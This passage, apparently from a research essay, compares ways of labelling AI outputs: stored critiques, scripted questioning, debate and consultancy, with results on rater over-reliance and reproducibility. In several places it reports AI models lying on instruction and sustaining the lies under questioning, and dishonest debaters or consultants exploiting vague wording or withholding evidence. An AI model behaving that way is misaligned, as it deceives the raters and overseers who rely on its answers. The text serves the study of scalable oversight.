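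Length and selection also affect this comparison, because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8 and had more room for minor points. Even so, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. Most of their mistakes came from not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long files, or exaggerating minor issues. Pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, so a laboratory that stores critiques from several models gets less variety than it would from the same number of people.

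Results from everyday software work are mixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from the more selective reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. These rates don't directly measure accuracy, since developers can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz recalled dismissing a comment as wrong and realizing only after an hour's work that it was right. A rater with a few minutes per item could easily make the same mistake, even with the critique on the screen.

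### When raters trust the critique too much

The main objection to fixed critiques is that raters may adopt the critic's verdict instead of using the critique to reach their own. Jain and colleagues tested this in their fact-checking study. They divided online raters into ten groups averaging 72 people, and each person rated about 36 sentences. One group worked without help, while the other nine saw different displays from the AI fact-checker, ranging from search results alone to a full report with quotations from sources, an explanation, verdicts and a confidence score.

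The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The last figure in the table is calculated from the paper's other results.

| Rater's accuracy | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

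Raters who saw the explanation and verdicts did better than unaided raters where the fact-checker was right and worse where it was wrong, and the gain only slightly outweighed the loss. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this over-reliance, and neither did showing a verdict and confidence score without the explanation. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered raters who saw the explanation and verdicts a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but these raters still relied too much on the fact-checker.

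Only the display that showed search results and quotations together significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when the fact-checker was wrong. Search results alone made little difference (68.7% accuracy). Raters who saw two reports arguing for opposite verdicts were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from unaided raters.

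Supporters of fixed critiques can therefore answer the objection by removing only the verdict from the stored text. For the sales function, the page could show the shopkeeper's request for zero on days without sales, an empty list as the input, and the resulting error message. The rater would still have to decide what to conclude from them.

Jain and colleagues also combined the two kinds of labels, using the fact-checker's verdicts where its confidence was high and a majority vote of raters elsewhere. Across all sentences, the combined labels were 89.3% accurate with unaided raters and 91.3% accurate with raters who saw search results and quotations. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the second group could include people from earlier rounds.

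Evidence does not always correct misplaced trust. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. One difference is that they had read the model's complete answer before looking for evidence, whereas Jain's raters saw the evidence without the fact-checker's conclusion. Laboratories can also ask raters for a first judgment before showing them any help. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labeling project in which people saw the model's output only after making their own choice, so that it would not influence them. A laboratory that does this can store both labels and see how often the critique changed a rater's mind, and in which direction.

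A display that helps beginners may not help them for long. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full report with its confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A laboratory would therefore have to retest even an unchanged critique as its raters gain experience.

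## The case for scripted questioning

The question that exposed the faulty sales function was which inputs could make it fail. A rater could ask that about almost any function, so a laboratory can write the question down and require it every time. Supporters of scripted questioning think most useful questions are this general. If they are right, a short set of rules could keep most of what raters find through conversation, and labels would depend less on which questions each rater happened to think of.

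The habits that Bowman and colleagues recorded in their chat experiment give them some support. So do the contradictions that Recchia's raters drew out, since a script can test for these by asking the same question twice. But neither study measured how much each habit contributed, so "most" is still a guess.

Limiting evaluators to the results of a fixed checklist can also make them agree more, at least when the evaluators are AI models. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), two AI models annotated transcripts of people talking to AI systems. The models agreed most when they first checked for a fixed list of 63 signals, such as a user expressing frustration, and then judged from the resulting report alone. Giving them the transcript as well generally lowered agreement.

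### Seven ways to fix part of a conversation

A laboratory can use any of these rules alone or combine them.

| Rule | Variation it removes | What the rater still chooses | What to log | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions to a fresh copy of the assistant | Choice, wording and order of questions; effects of earlier chat | How to read the replies; the label | Script and assistant versions, settings, every raw reply | Writing and testing the questions |
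| One true/false question per candidate answer, with resets | Effect of one reply on the next | What to make of conflicting replies | Each reply and reset | A separate query for every candidate |
| Menu of follow-ups | Wording; long detours | Which follow-ups to open | Choices offered and opened | Designing the branches |
| Random draw from a sealed pool | Raters' habits in picking questions | How to read the replies; the label | Pool version and the draw | Keeping the pool secret and refilling it |
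| A model asks, a person judges | Raters' skill at questioning | The label | Both models' versions and instructions, full transcript | A second model, whose blind spots affect every session |
| Minimum number of rounds | Very early stopping | The questions; whether to continue | Provisional label after each round | Extra time on easy items |
| Independent sessions, with review of disagreements | None within a session, but it exposes differences between sessions | Whatever the session's other rules allow | All labels and the reviewer's reasons | At least twice the labour |

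A fresh copy is a new session that contains the item and nothing from earlier conversations. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this setup using Claude Opus 4.6 and a standard prompt covering factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the intended setting, possible misreadings and missing content. The model reviewed 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Reviews by a fresh copy scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work, but the two conditions also differed in the language of the review. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly below the fresh copy. Even the fresh copy found only 27% of the planted errors, so raters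 should not treat a clean report as proof that the work is sound.

Song ran the fresh review three times on the same material, and it scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%, so the replies evidently varied even though the questions were fixed. A laboratory that lets replies vary has to save each one word for word. Song's records were transcriptions without the raw output. For one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the recorded findings appeared verbatim in the program that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these findings were unedited model output and excluded the run. Including it would have made the fresh review's lead over the single same-session review statistically significant.

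For items with several candidate answers, software can ask the assistant about each answer separately and clear its memory between questions, so the assistant can't adjust a reply to match an earlier one. If only one of four candidates can be right and the assistant replies "true" to two of them, at least one of those replies is wrong, and the rater knows to check those two.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used resets to remove human interpretation as well. After a statement that might be a lie, they asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, returning it to the same point before each one. A statistical formula then turned the answers into a probability that the statement was a lie. They fitted the formula to lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, but it also worked on other models and on lies in role-played sales conversations. They counted a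 false answer as a lie only if the model normally answered that question correctly, so the method is not designed to catch honest mistakes. GPT-3.5 maintained its lies in more than 80% of cases when they asked follow-up questions, so "Are you sure?" would be a poor question to include in a script.

A menu gives raters some room to react. After each reply, raters might be able to see the relevant line, get an example or have a term explained, choosing one of these or none before the next question. Over five questions, that gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible routes, but the laboratory has tested every question on every route and can see which follow-ups raters open.

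People can follow a script and still ask follow-up questions. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) studied people who interview users about what a piece of software should do. Interviewers whose scripts were managed with AI help covered an average of 17.9 of their 18.9 scripted questions and asked 33.7 follow-ups. A comparison group covered 13.3 of 19.4 and asked 16.3 follow-ups. The comparison group's results also suggest that giving raters a list of questions is not enough to ensure they ask every one.

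Sealed question pools are meant to keep scripted questioning from becoming predictable. The laboratory writes a large set of questions and gives an outsider a dated copy, and software draws a few at random at the start of each session. The log records the draw, so a rater cannot secretly discard an inconvenient question and draw again. But a session can miss important questions by chance. Suppose 4 of the 40 questions in a pool would expose a certain flaw. A session that draws 6 questions misses all 4 about 51% of the time, and one that draws 12 misses them about 22% of the time. Asking the essential questions in every session and drawing only the rest is therefore safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that even nonsense questions helped to detect lies, and they hope that a model would struggle to prepare for arbitrary ones. They did not test lies that a model had learned as a by-product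 of reinforcement learning.

A second model can also ask the questions. In *LM vs LM* (2023), an examiner model receives a claim and writes questions for the model that made it. The examiner then reads the answers and asks follow-ups until it has none left or reaches a limit on turns. A person can judge the finished transcript. In an experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), for example, GPT-4-Turbo questioned an AI expert for human judges. The rater doesn't need to be good at questioning, but can't pursue a doubt that the examiner overlooked.

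Rules about stopping come mainly from debate experiments, in which two experts argue for opposite answers and a rater, called the judge, picks one. Some judges stop too soon, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) suggests requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind. Other experiments fix the length. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had three rounds but could question either debater. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also gave each debater three turns, of up to 100 words each. Extra rounds can also make results worse. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a second round of AI review lowered performance and raised false positives by 62%.

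Independent sessions can be combined with any of the other rules. Suppose two raters label each item "correct" or "incorrect" and each has an independent 80% chance of being right. Both will be right on 64% of items, both wrong on 4%, and split on 32%. If a reviewer settles every split correctly, the final labels are 96% accurate. This requires two sessions per item and a review of about one item in three. However, raters who make the same mistake agree with each other, so nobody reviews the item.

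*You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) used this procedure to label psychological defence mechanisms in 2,336 statements. Two trained annotators worked separately, reached a kappa of 0.639, and then settled their disagreements together, using a handbook. Both had seen suggestions from the same software, which may explain some of their agreement. Practice and revisions to the guidelines probably helped too, since kappa had risen from 0.426 in their second training round to 0.667 in the fourth.

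### Questions to an earlier copy

An assistant that answers a question late in a conversation can fit its answer to everything said since its original claim. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in debates run at OpenAI. People standing in for capable AI systems debated physics puzzles in front of judges who did not know the answers. The debater with the wrong answer could use a vague phrase and later choose the meaning that suited them. In a puzzle about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice and the air or just the ice.

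Their remedy was cross-examination. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it, in up to 200 characters, to a copy of the opponent from the moment of writing. The copy replies in up to 200 characters, and the debater can quote the exchange to the judge. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, a point Barnes and Christiano stress in *Debate update* (2020), so it has to commit to a meaning without knowing which one will help.

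In one of their examples, a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the opponent disputes the second count, the debater can say that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent then objects that this counts 5 twice, the debater can say that "between" excludes 5.

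The opponent therefore asks the earlier copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the answer is yes, the opponent attacks the total, because 5 appears in both counts. If the answer is no, the opponent attacks the second count, because only 7 is left. If the answer changes when the opponent repeats the question, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

Software can recreate the earlier copy of a language model by resending the conversation up to the claim and adding the new question. One substitute for human debaters, which Barnes and colleagues had not yet tested, was to form teams of two and have one member of each team wait outside during the debate. The absent member would then read the debate up to the disputed statement and answer the question.

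One debate protocol lets a debater ask a model the same question about ten times and show the judge only the most useful answer. A laboratory that uses this method for labeling should log every answer. If nine answers agree and one differs, the different one may reflect only random variation in the model's wording.

Cross-examination works against vague or shifting claims, but does little against a long, consistent argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments, and that the honest debater might know the conclusion was false without being able to find the faulty step. They concluded that judges can trust a large argument only when checking steps at random would probably reveal any flaw.

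Later theoretical work uses the same name for a different procedure. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a version without an earlier copy, in which one AI system states the probability of each next step in a computation and the other either accepts the figure or stops the debate to dispute it.

### A script for the sales function

The invented script below combines several of these rules. The item is the sales function, which should return zero on a day without sales but stops with an error. Software asks all the questions, and the rater does only step 5.

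| Step | Question or action | Record for this item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask a fresh copy of the assistant to list everything the request requires | The average of the day's sales; zero if there were no sales |
| 2 | Ask the same copy which inputs the function handles correctly, and save the conversation | "Any list of sales" |
| 3 | Ask another fresh copy for three allowed inputs that are likely to cause trouble | An empty list; a list with refunds; a very long list |
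| 4 | Return to the conversation saved at step 2 and ask whether the claim covers each input, with a reset after each question | Yes; yes; yes |
| 5 | Run the function on each input and compare the result with the requirements | Empty list: error instead of zero. Other lists: correct average |
| 6 | Apply the label rule | "Incorrect" |

The label is "incorrect" if any result at step 5 breaks a requirement from step 1, and "correct" if every result meets the requirements. If a reply is missing or unreadable, or the rater thinks the list of requirements is wrong, the item goes to a reviewer without a label.

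Under the script, the rater who earlier asked only about the formula, refunds and long lists would also have to test the empty list. A rater who thinks a day without sales hardly matters would still enter "incorrect", because zero is the requested result and the rule has no exception for rare cases. The whole script takes six short replies from the assistant and three runs of the function.

Step 4 is the cross-examination. In this case the test run already settles the label, but the saved copy's reply shows that the assistant's claim was false and not just loosely worded. If the reply had excluded empty lists from "any list of sales", the claim still would not have supported the label "correct", because the request covers days without sales.

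The log needs to include the versions of the script and the assistant, the sampling settings, every raw reply, the conversation saved at step 2, the results of the test runs, and a record of any failures. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of AI judges debated their verdicts. In one pairing, final verdicts were about 32 percentage points more accurate than first-round verdicts. But the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and replaced an unreadable later verdict with the previous one. The researchers had not saved the raw replies or marked these failures, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

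The script's weak point is step 3. If the assistant fails to suggest an empty list, the rater never tests one. If this happens in every session, every rater approves the function, and a mistake that only one rater might have made without the script is made by all of them. The laboratory can reduce this risk by adding an empty input to every test in version 2 of the script, whatever the assistant suggests.

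A laboratory can also look for weak questions before they affect many labels. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes a way to do this for a yes-or-no checklist used to assess published studies. The researchers compared a person's answers with those of several language models, item by item, revised the checklist, and measured agreement again. A laboratory could do the same with its raters' answers at each step of a script. For instance, if raters often disagree at step 5 about whether a result meets the requirements, the laboratory can reword that step and use the version numbers in the log to find the labels that may need redoing.

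## Whether questioning makes labels more accurate

When a laboratory lets raters question an assistant freely, each label takes longer and may depend on what the rater happened to ask. More accurate labels could justify the extra time and variation, but if questioning does not improve accuracy, the variation has no benefit.

The closest tests compare debates with consultancies. In a consultancy, a judge questions one expert, who has to defend an assigned answer, right or wrong. In a debate, two experts defend opposite answers. Michael and colleagues devised the consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to sound truthful without being truthful.

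A debate is static if the judge only reads the finished transcript. The transcript is then a fixed text, but unlike a single critique, it has two sides. A debater who praised the sales function and left out the empty list would give the opponent an easy way to win, whereas a stored critique has no opponent to point out what it omits.

### Adding questions to a debate

Khan and colleagues tested the same kind of debate with and without a judge's questions. The judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story from QuALITY. They could not see the text, unlike Bowman's raters, who could search it. The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that had access to the full story and could quote from it. Software marked every quotation that matched the text. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words of argument.

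Khan and colleagues gave 21 judges 47 test questions each and collected 953 judgments, spread roughly evenly over four protocols.

| Protocol | Experts | Who questions them between rounds | Who picks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Two | Nobody | Human judge |
| Interactive debate | Two | The human judge | Human judge |
| Static consultancy | One | GPT-4-Turbo | Human judge |
| Interactive consultancy | One | The human judge | Human judge |

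Judges were right about 88% of the time in both static debates and interactive ones, where they could question the debaters. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues were surprised that questioning did not measurably improve accuracy, since a judge who can ask questions can direct the debaters to whatever seems most uncertain.

The experiment is evidence against a large benefit from questioning, but it could easily have missed a benefit of three percentage points. With about 240 judgments per protocol, the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of debate has a margin of error of about six points, and somewhat more because the same judges and questions recur. The judges also had only two chances to speak in each debate.

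The judges' mistakes suggest why questions did so little to improve accuracy. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong label, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. A debater failed to address a judge's question in only 5%. A judge who has never seen the story can ask for better quotations but does not know which passage to ask for.

Discarding doubtful labels worked better. When Khan and colleagues dropped static-debate judgments with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. But the software generated a new debate for every judge, even in the static protocol, so the gain from combining answers may have come from using different judges, different debates or both. A laboratory that stored one debate per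 item and showed it to every judge might gain less.

Discussing a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy much either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 105 people read a debate and then discussed it with two AI models, each arguing for one side. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change. Another 127 people discussed the debate with one another, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Average confidence rose by about five points in both groups.

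### Questioning a single expert

Questions should matter more when there is only one expert, because nobody else will object. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges gave the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies, which have one expert, and 12% of debates, which have two.

In the static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and the human judge read the exchange afterwards. The static and interactive versions differed in who asked the questions, but both included questioning, so the static version was not a fixed critique. None of the protocols had judges read an assessment that one expert had written without being questioned.

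Khan and colleagues observed no significant differences between the static and interactive protocols, though the judges' own questions may have helped a little. Debate beat consultancy more clearly when GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions (p = 0.001) than when the judges did (p = 0.048). Accuracy in debates was the same in both cases, so the judges probably did somewhat better in consultancies when they asked their own questions, but comparing the two p-values does not test that difference.

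AI judges in consultancies also became more accurate as the number of rounds increased, which hints that questioning helps. Khan and colleagues suspect that further questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. But more rounds also gave the judge more arguments and quotations to read, so the questions may not have caused the improvement.

Michael and colleagues used people as experts, including students from New York University's debate team. The questions again came from QuALITY, and the judges could not read the stories. In both debates and consultancies, the judge could question the experts and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

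Judges could ask questions in both debates and consultancies, so that ten-point difference measures what an opposing expert adds beyond questioning. Judges did worse in consultancies even though these lasted longer (an average of 4.0 rounds, against 2.7 for debates) and consultants quoted more of the story per round. The comparison is imperfect because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy protocol until June, and the group of participants changed during the study. The difference was also only just significant (p = 0.04).

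In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong label (about 13 of 25), the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of their consultancies that ended in a wrong label. A consultant could quote passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoid the one that refuted it. When further questions produced nothing, the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding such a passage or none existed.

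Careful questioning sometimes brought out the evidence, and it worked better when the consultant lied unconvincingly. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 80% of consultancies and 78% of debates, not a significant difference. In the consultancies, judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because they noticed obvious falsehoods. But human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

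### A more capable consultant

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, describes a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. The questions were about scientific and technological developments, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Participants chose between two statements, took part in a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. They were not supposed to look anything up.

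The paper covers 507 human judgments in five experiments, but its comparison of debate with consultancy uses 172 of them. The table shows the number of people who changed their answers, whereas the researchers reported percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
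| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% and 68% | 57% and 73% |

The debate group only read a finished transcript. The consultancy participants probably asked their own questions, since the judge's role was to pose questions and the sessions took place on a chat platform. If so, their confidence rose the most but their accuracy did not improve, while the debate group became more accurate.

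The final accuracies differ by nine points, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The changes of mind are stronger evidence. In the debate group, only four right answers became wrong. Guessing again would have produced far more such changes, though it might also have raised the group's accuracy, which started below 50%. In the consultancy group, 34 of 80 people changed their answers, almost equally often in each direction, as one would expect if they followed a consultant who is wrong half the time.

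These results don't isolate the effect of questioning, because the debate group also heard from both sides. Unlike an ordinary assistant, the consultants also had to base every argument on an assigned general belief, for example that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed.

### Judges who stopped too soon

Michael and colleagues found that a third of the mistakes in human debates occurred in sessions that ended early. In 25% of the debates judged wrongly, the judge decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge switched to the other answer and ended the debate at once, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning.

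There were about 24 wrong debates, so these percentages represent roughly eight sessions. Stopping early may not have caused the errors, since judges also stop early when a question is easy, and the average debate lasted less than three rounds. A fair estimate of the harm would compare debates that ended early with debates that ended late on questions of the same difficulty. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the number of rounds at three.

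Judges also differed in accuracy. The top two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck may explain part of this. A judge whose true accuracy was 84% would have about a 4% chance of getting 18 out of 18 right, and up to 19 judges could have produced such a run. But if the difference is real, an average for "questioning" hides large differences between judges, and a laboratory might gain more from choosing good judges than from choosing between chat and a fixed text.

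In 38% of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the judge overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater had already made. More questions would have helped these judges only if the answers led them back to that argument.

### One critique instead of a debate

In the QuALITY experiments, the judge can't see the story, so an expert can help just by quoting it. A rater grading code can usually see both the request and the answer, but needs help checking the answer.

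*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this situation with AI judges. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model labeled the answer "correct" or "incorrect". In the consultancy, the strong model defended its answer. In the debate, a critic also read the answer and could agree or disagree with it. Neither the strong model nor the critic had to defend a position it had not chosen, so both setups resemble ordinary labeling more than the experiments with assigned answers do.

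The researchers scored the labels by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". A judge therefore cannot score well by approving everything. The table shows how much higher the score was with debate than with consultancy.

| Answering model | Judge | Task | Gain with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
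| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This is useful for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake.

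For these judges, almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, a single written critique. The judges' scores did not measurably change when Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, in which the two sides answered each other. In preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers also let the judge ask questions between rounds. This had no significant effect on accuracy, so they left it out of the main experiment.

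Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critique, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five critic–judge pairs. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often after receiving a critique. Jain's human raters similarly relied too much on the fact-checker.

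The study supports the fixed critique more directly than the debates over hidden stories do. But its judges were models, so the preliminary test of questions from a model cannot show how much a person would gain from asking questions.

### From consultants to a cooperative assistant

A cooperative assistant should be easier to question than a consultant. If a rater asks for the passage that counts against its answer, the assistant will try to find one, while a consultant defending a wrong answer has a reason to choose another passage. Questioning still may not reveal the assistant's honest mistakes, because it may respond to a request for more detail by repeating the same mistake at greater length.

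The accuracy of a consultancy also depends on how often the expert is wrong. In the human consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer. For an overall accuracy of 74% with an even split, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right one. Suppose the same judges behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time:

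0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.852

Raters who question the assistant would label about 85% of the items correctly. Accepting its answer every time would get 90% right. At these rates, questioning is more accurate than always accepting the answer only if the assistant is right less than about 83% of the time.

Real raters would probably trust such an assistant more than they trusted a consultant, so they would reject fewer right answers but also catch fewer wrong ones. The calculation shows why a score from consultancies cannot be used to predict results in open chat. A laboratory needs to measure how often questioning leads raters to correct a wrong answer and how often it leads them to abandon a right one.

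So far, the debate results show almost no measured benefit from letting raters ask questions when they already have a good text. This is consistent with the large gains from chat over no help. Most of the debate evidence comes from two-sided texts, though, and a critique from one source may leave raters with more to ask about.

Showing raters a second side does not guarantee accuracy either. Two opposing fact-checking reports did not significantly improve the accuracy of Jain's raters, though those reports did not respond to each other. Two-sided text seems to help when one side can point to evidence that the rater can recognize as decisive. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were much more accurate when they saw only quotations from the story than when they also saw the debaters' arguments.

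### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would use one cooperative assistant throughout, with no assigned side, and items whose correct labels the researchers already know, such as code answers with hidden test cases. The assistant would write one critique of each answer, and the researchers would randomly assign each rater to one of four groups.

| Group | What raters get | What the group is for |
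|---|---|---|
| Critique | The stored critique | The standard for comparison |
| Chat | The same critique, then free questions to the assistant | Whether being able to ask improves the label |
| Borrowed chat | The same critique and another rater's finished chat about the item | Whether the benefit comes from asking or from the information |
| Script | The same critique, then replies to a set list of questions | Whether a rule can obtain the same information |

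All four groups would have the same time limit and the same access to the code, and nobody would learn the correct labels during the study. The researchers would count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, because a method that makes raters stricter can reduce the first while increasing the second. They would also record a provisional label after the critique to see which labels the chat changed.

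The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. It would need about 900 labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, and more if each rater labels many items. Khan and colleagues had about 240 labels per protocol, enough to reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points.

If the chat group beat the critique group but not the borrowed-chat group, the benefit would come from the information that questions bring out. A laboratory could then store one good conversation for each item and show it to every rater. If the chat group beat both, raters would be gaining something from asking their own questions that they could not get from reading a stored text. If the script group did as well as the chat group, the laboratory could get the more accurate labels without letting each rater choose the questions.

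## How much labels vary between raters and sessions

A laboratory needs to know how reproducible each method's labels are, as well as how accurate they are. The more the labels vary, the more of them it has to buy to average out the variation.

### Four parts of a score

Suppose raters score each answer from 0 to 10. Statisticians can treat every score as a sum:

score = overall average + item + rater + rater-by-item + session

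The item part is how far above or below the average raters in general place this answer. The rater part is one person's general strictness. The rater-by-item part is one person's reaction to one answer. For example, a programmer might take more points off the sales function for failing on an empty list than a shopkeeper would. The session part is whatever would change if the same rater labelled the same item again. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the size of each part. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the scores.

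A single unusual rater can greatly increase the variation between raters. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on whether a text contained stigma for 62% of items. In the next round, a newcomer joined two of them and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%.

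Strictness matters less when raters choose between two answers, because someone who takes two points off everything still picks the same winner. Differences in how raters judge particular items remain. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long gap, with the two responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. But on the question about meaning, the average rank correlation between annotators was only 0.445, so they ordered the pairs differently from one another even though each was fairly consistent.

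### What a conversation adds

With a fixed critique, variation between sessions comes only from the rater, who may be more attentive on one day than another. A conversation adds five more sources.

| Source | In the sales example | How a laboratory could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | The rater asks about refunds and never about failing inputs | Script the questions |
| Order | The rater first asks whether the code is right, and the assistant defends its "yes" from then on | Fix the order, or reset before each question |
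| Stopping point | The rater stops one question before the empty list would have come up | Set the number of questions |
| Sampled replies | The assistant mentions the empty list in one session and omits it in the next | Store the replies and reuse them |
| Silent model updates | The provider changes the model in June but keeps its name | Use a dated version, or run the model in-house |

Model updates can also cause systematic error. An update affects every later session, so all the labels from those sessions may share a mistake.

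People question the same assistant in very different ways. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) let people chat with GPT-5.5 while they solved board-game puzzles. Of the 165 people who finished the Connect Four study, 26 never wrote to the assistant, and the other 139 sent an average of 2.8 messages each.

Li and colleagues gave the assistant the best next move every time, but what people learned from it depended on how they asked. In a second study, with the game Othello, asking directly for a move made the odds that the assistant would name one about 13 times higher, while asking about the rules or the board made this much less likely. The researchers then replayed real conversations with only one message reworded, and the replies shifted in the expected direction with all four models. The participants were players,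 not raters, but raters who word the same doubt differently could presumably also get different help.

### Different replies to the same question

A rater who repeats every question word for word may still get different replies, because the assistant samples its words. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so the same question should always get the same reply.

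In practice, a language model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 test in which engineers asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

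The replies differed because the load on the server varied. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server handles more requests at once, which changes the order of the additions and sometimes changes which word is most likely. When the engineers made the order independent of the load, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix also slowed the computation. In a separate test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

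Laboratories that rent a model have less control. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists unannounced updates and changes to the provider's software among the reasons identical requests get different replies. As one precaution, the researchers ran any two methods they wanted to compare on the same day. *Dating the Model* (2026) traces some differences to the current date in the model's hidden instructions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the type and number of processors also affect replies, especially from reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain of reasoning.

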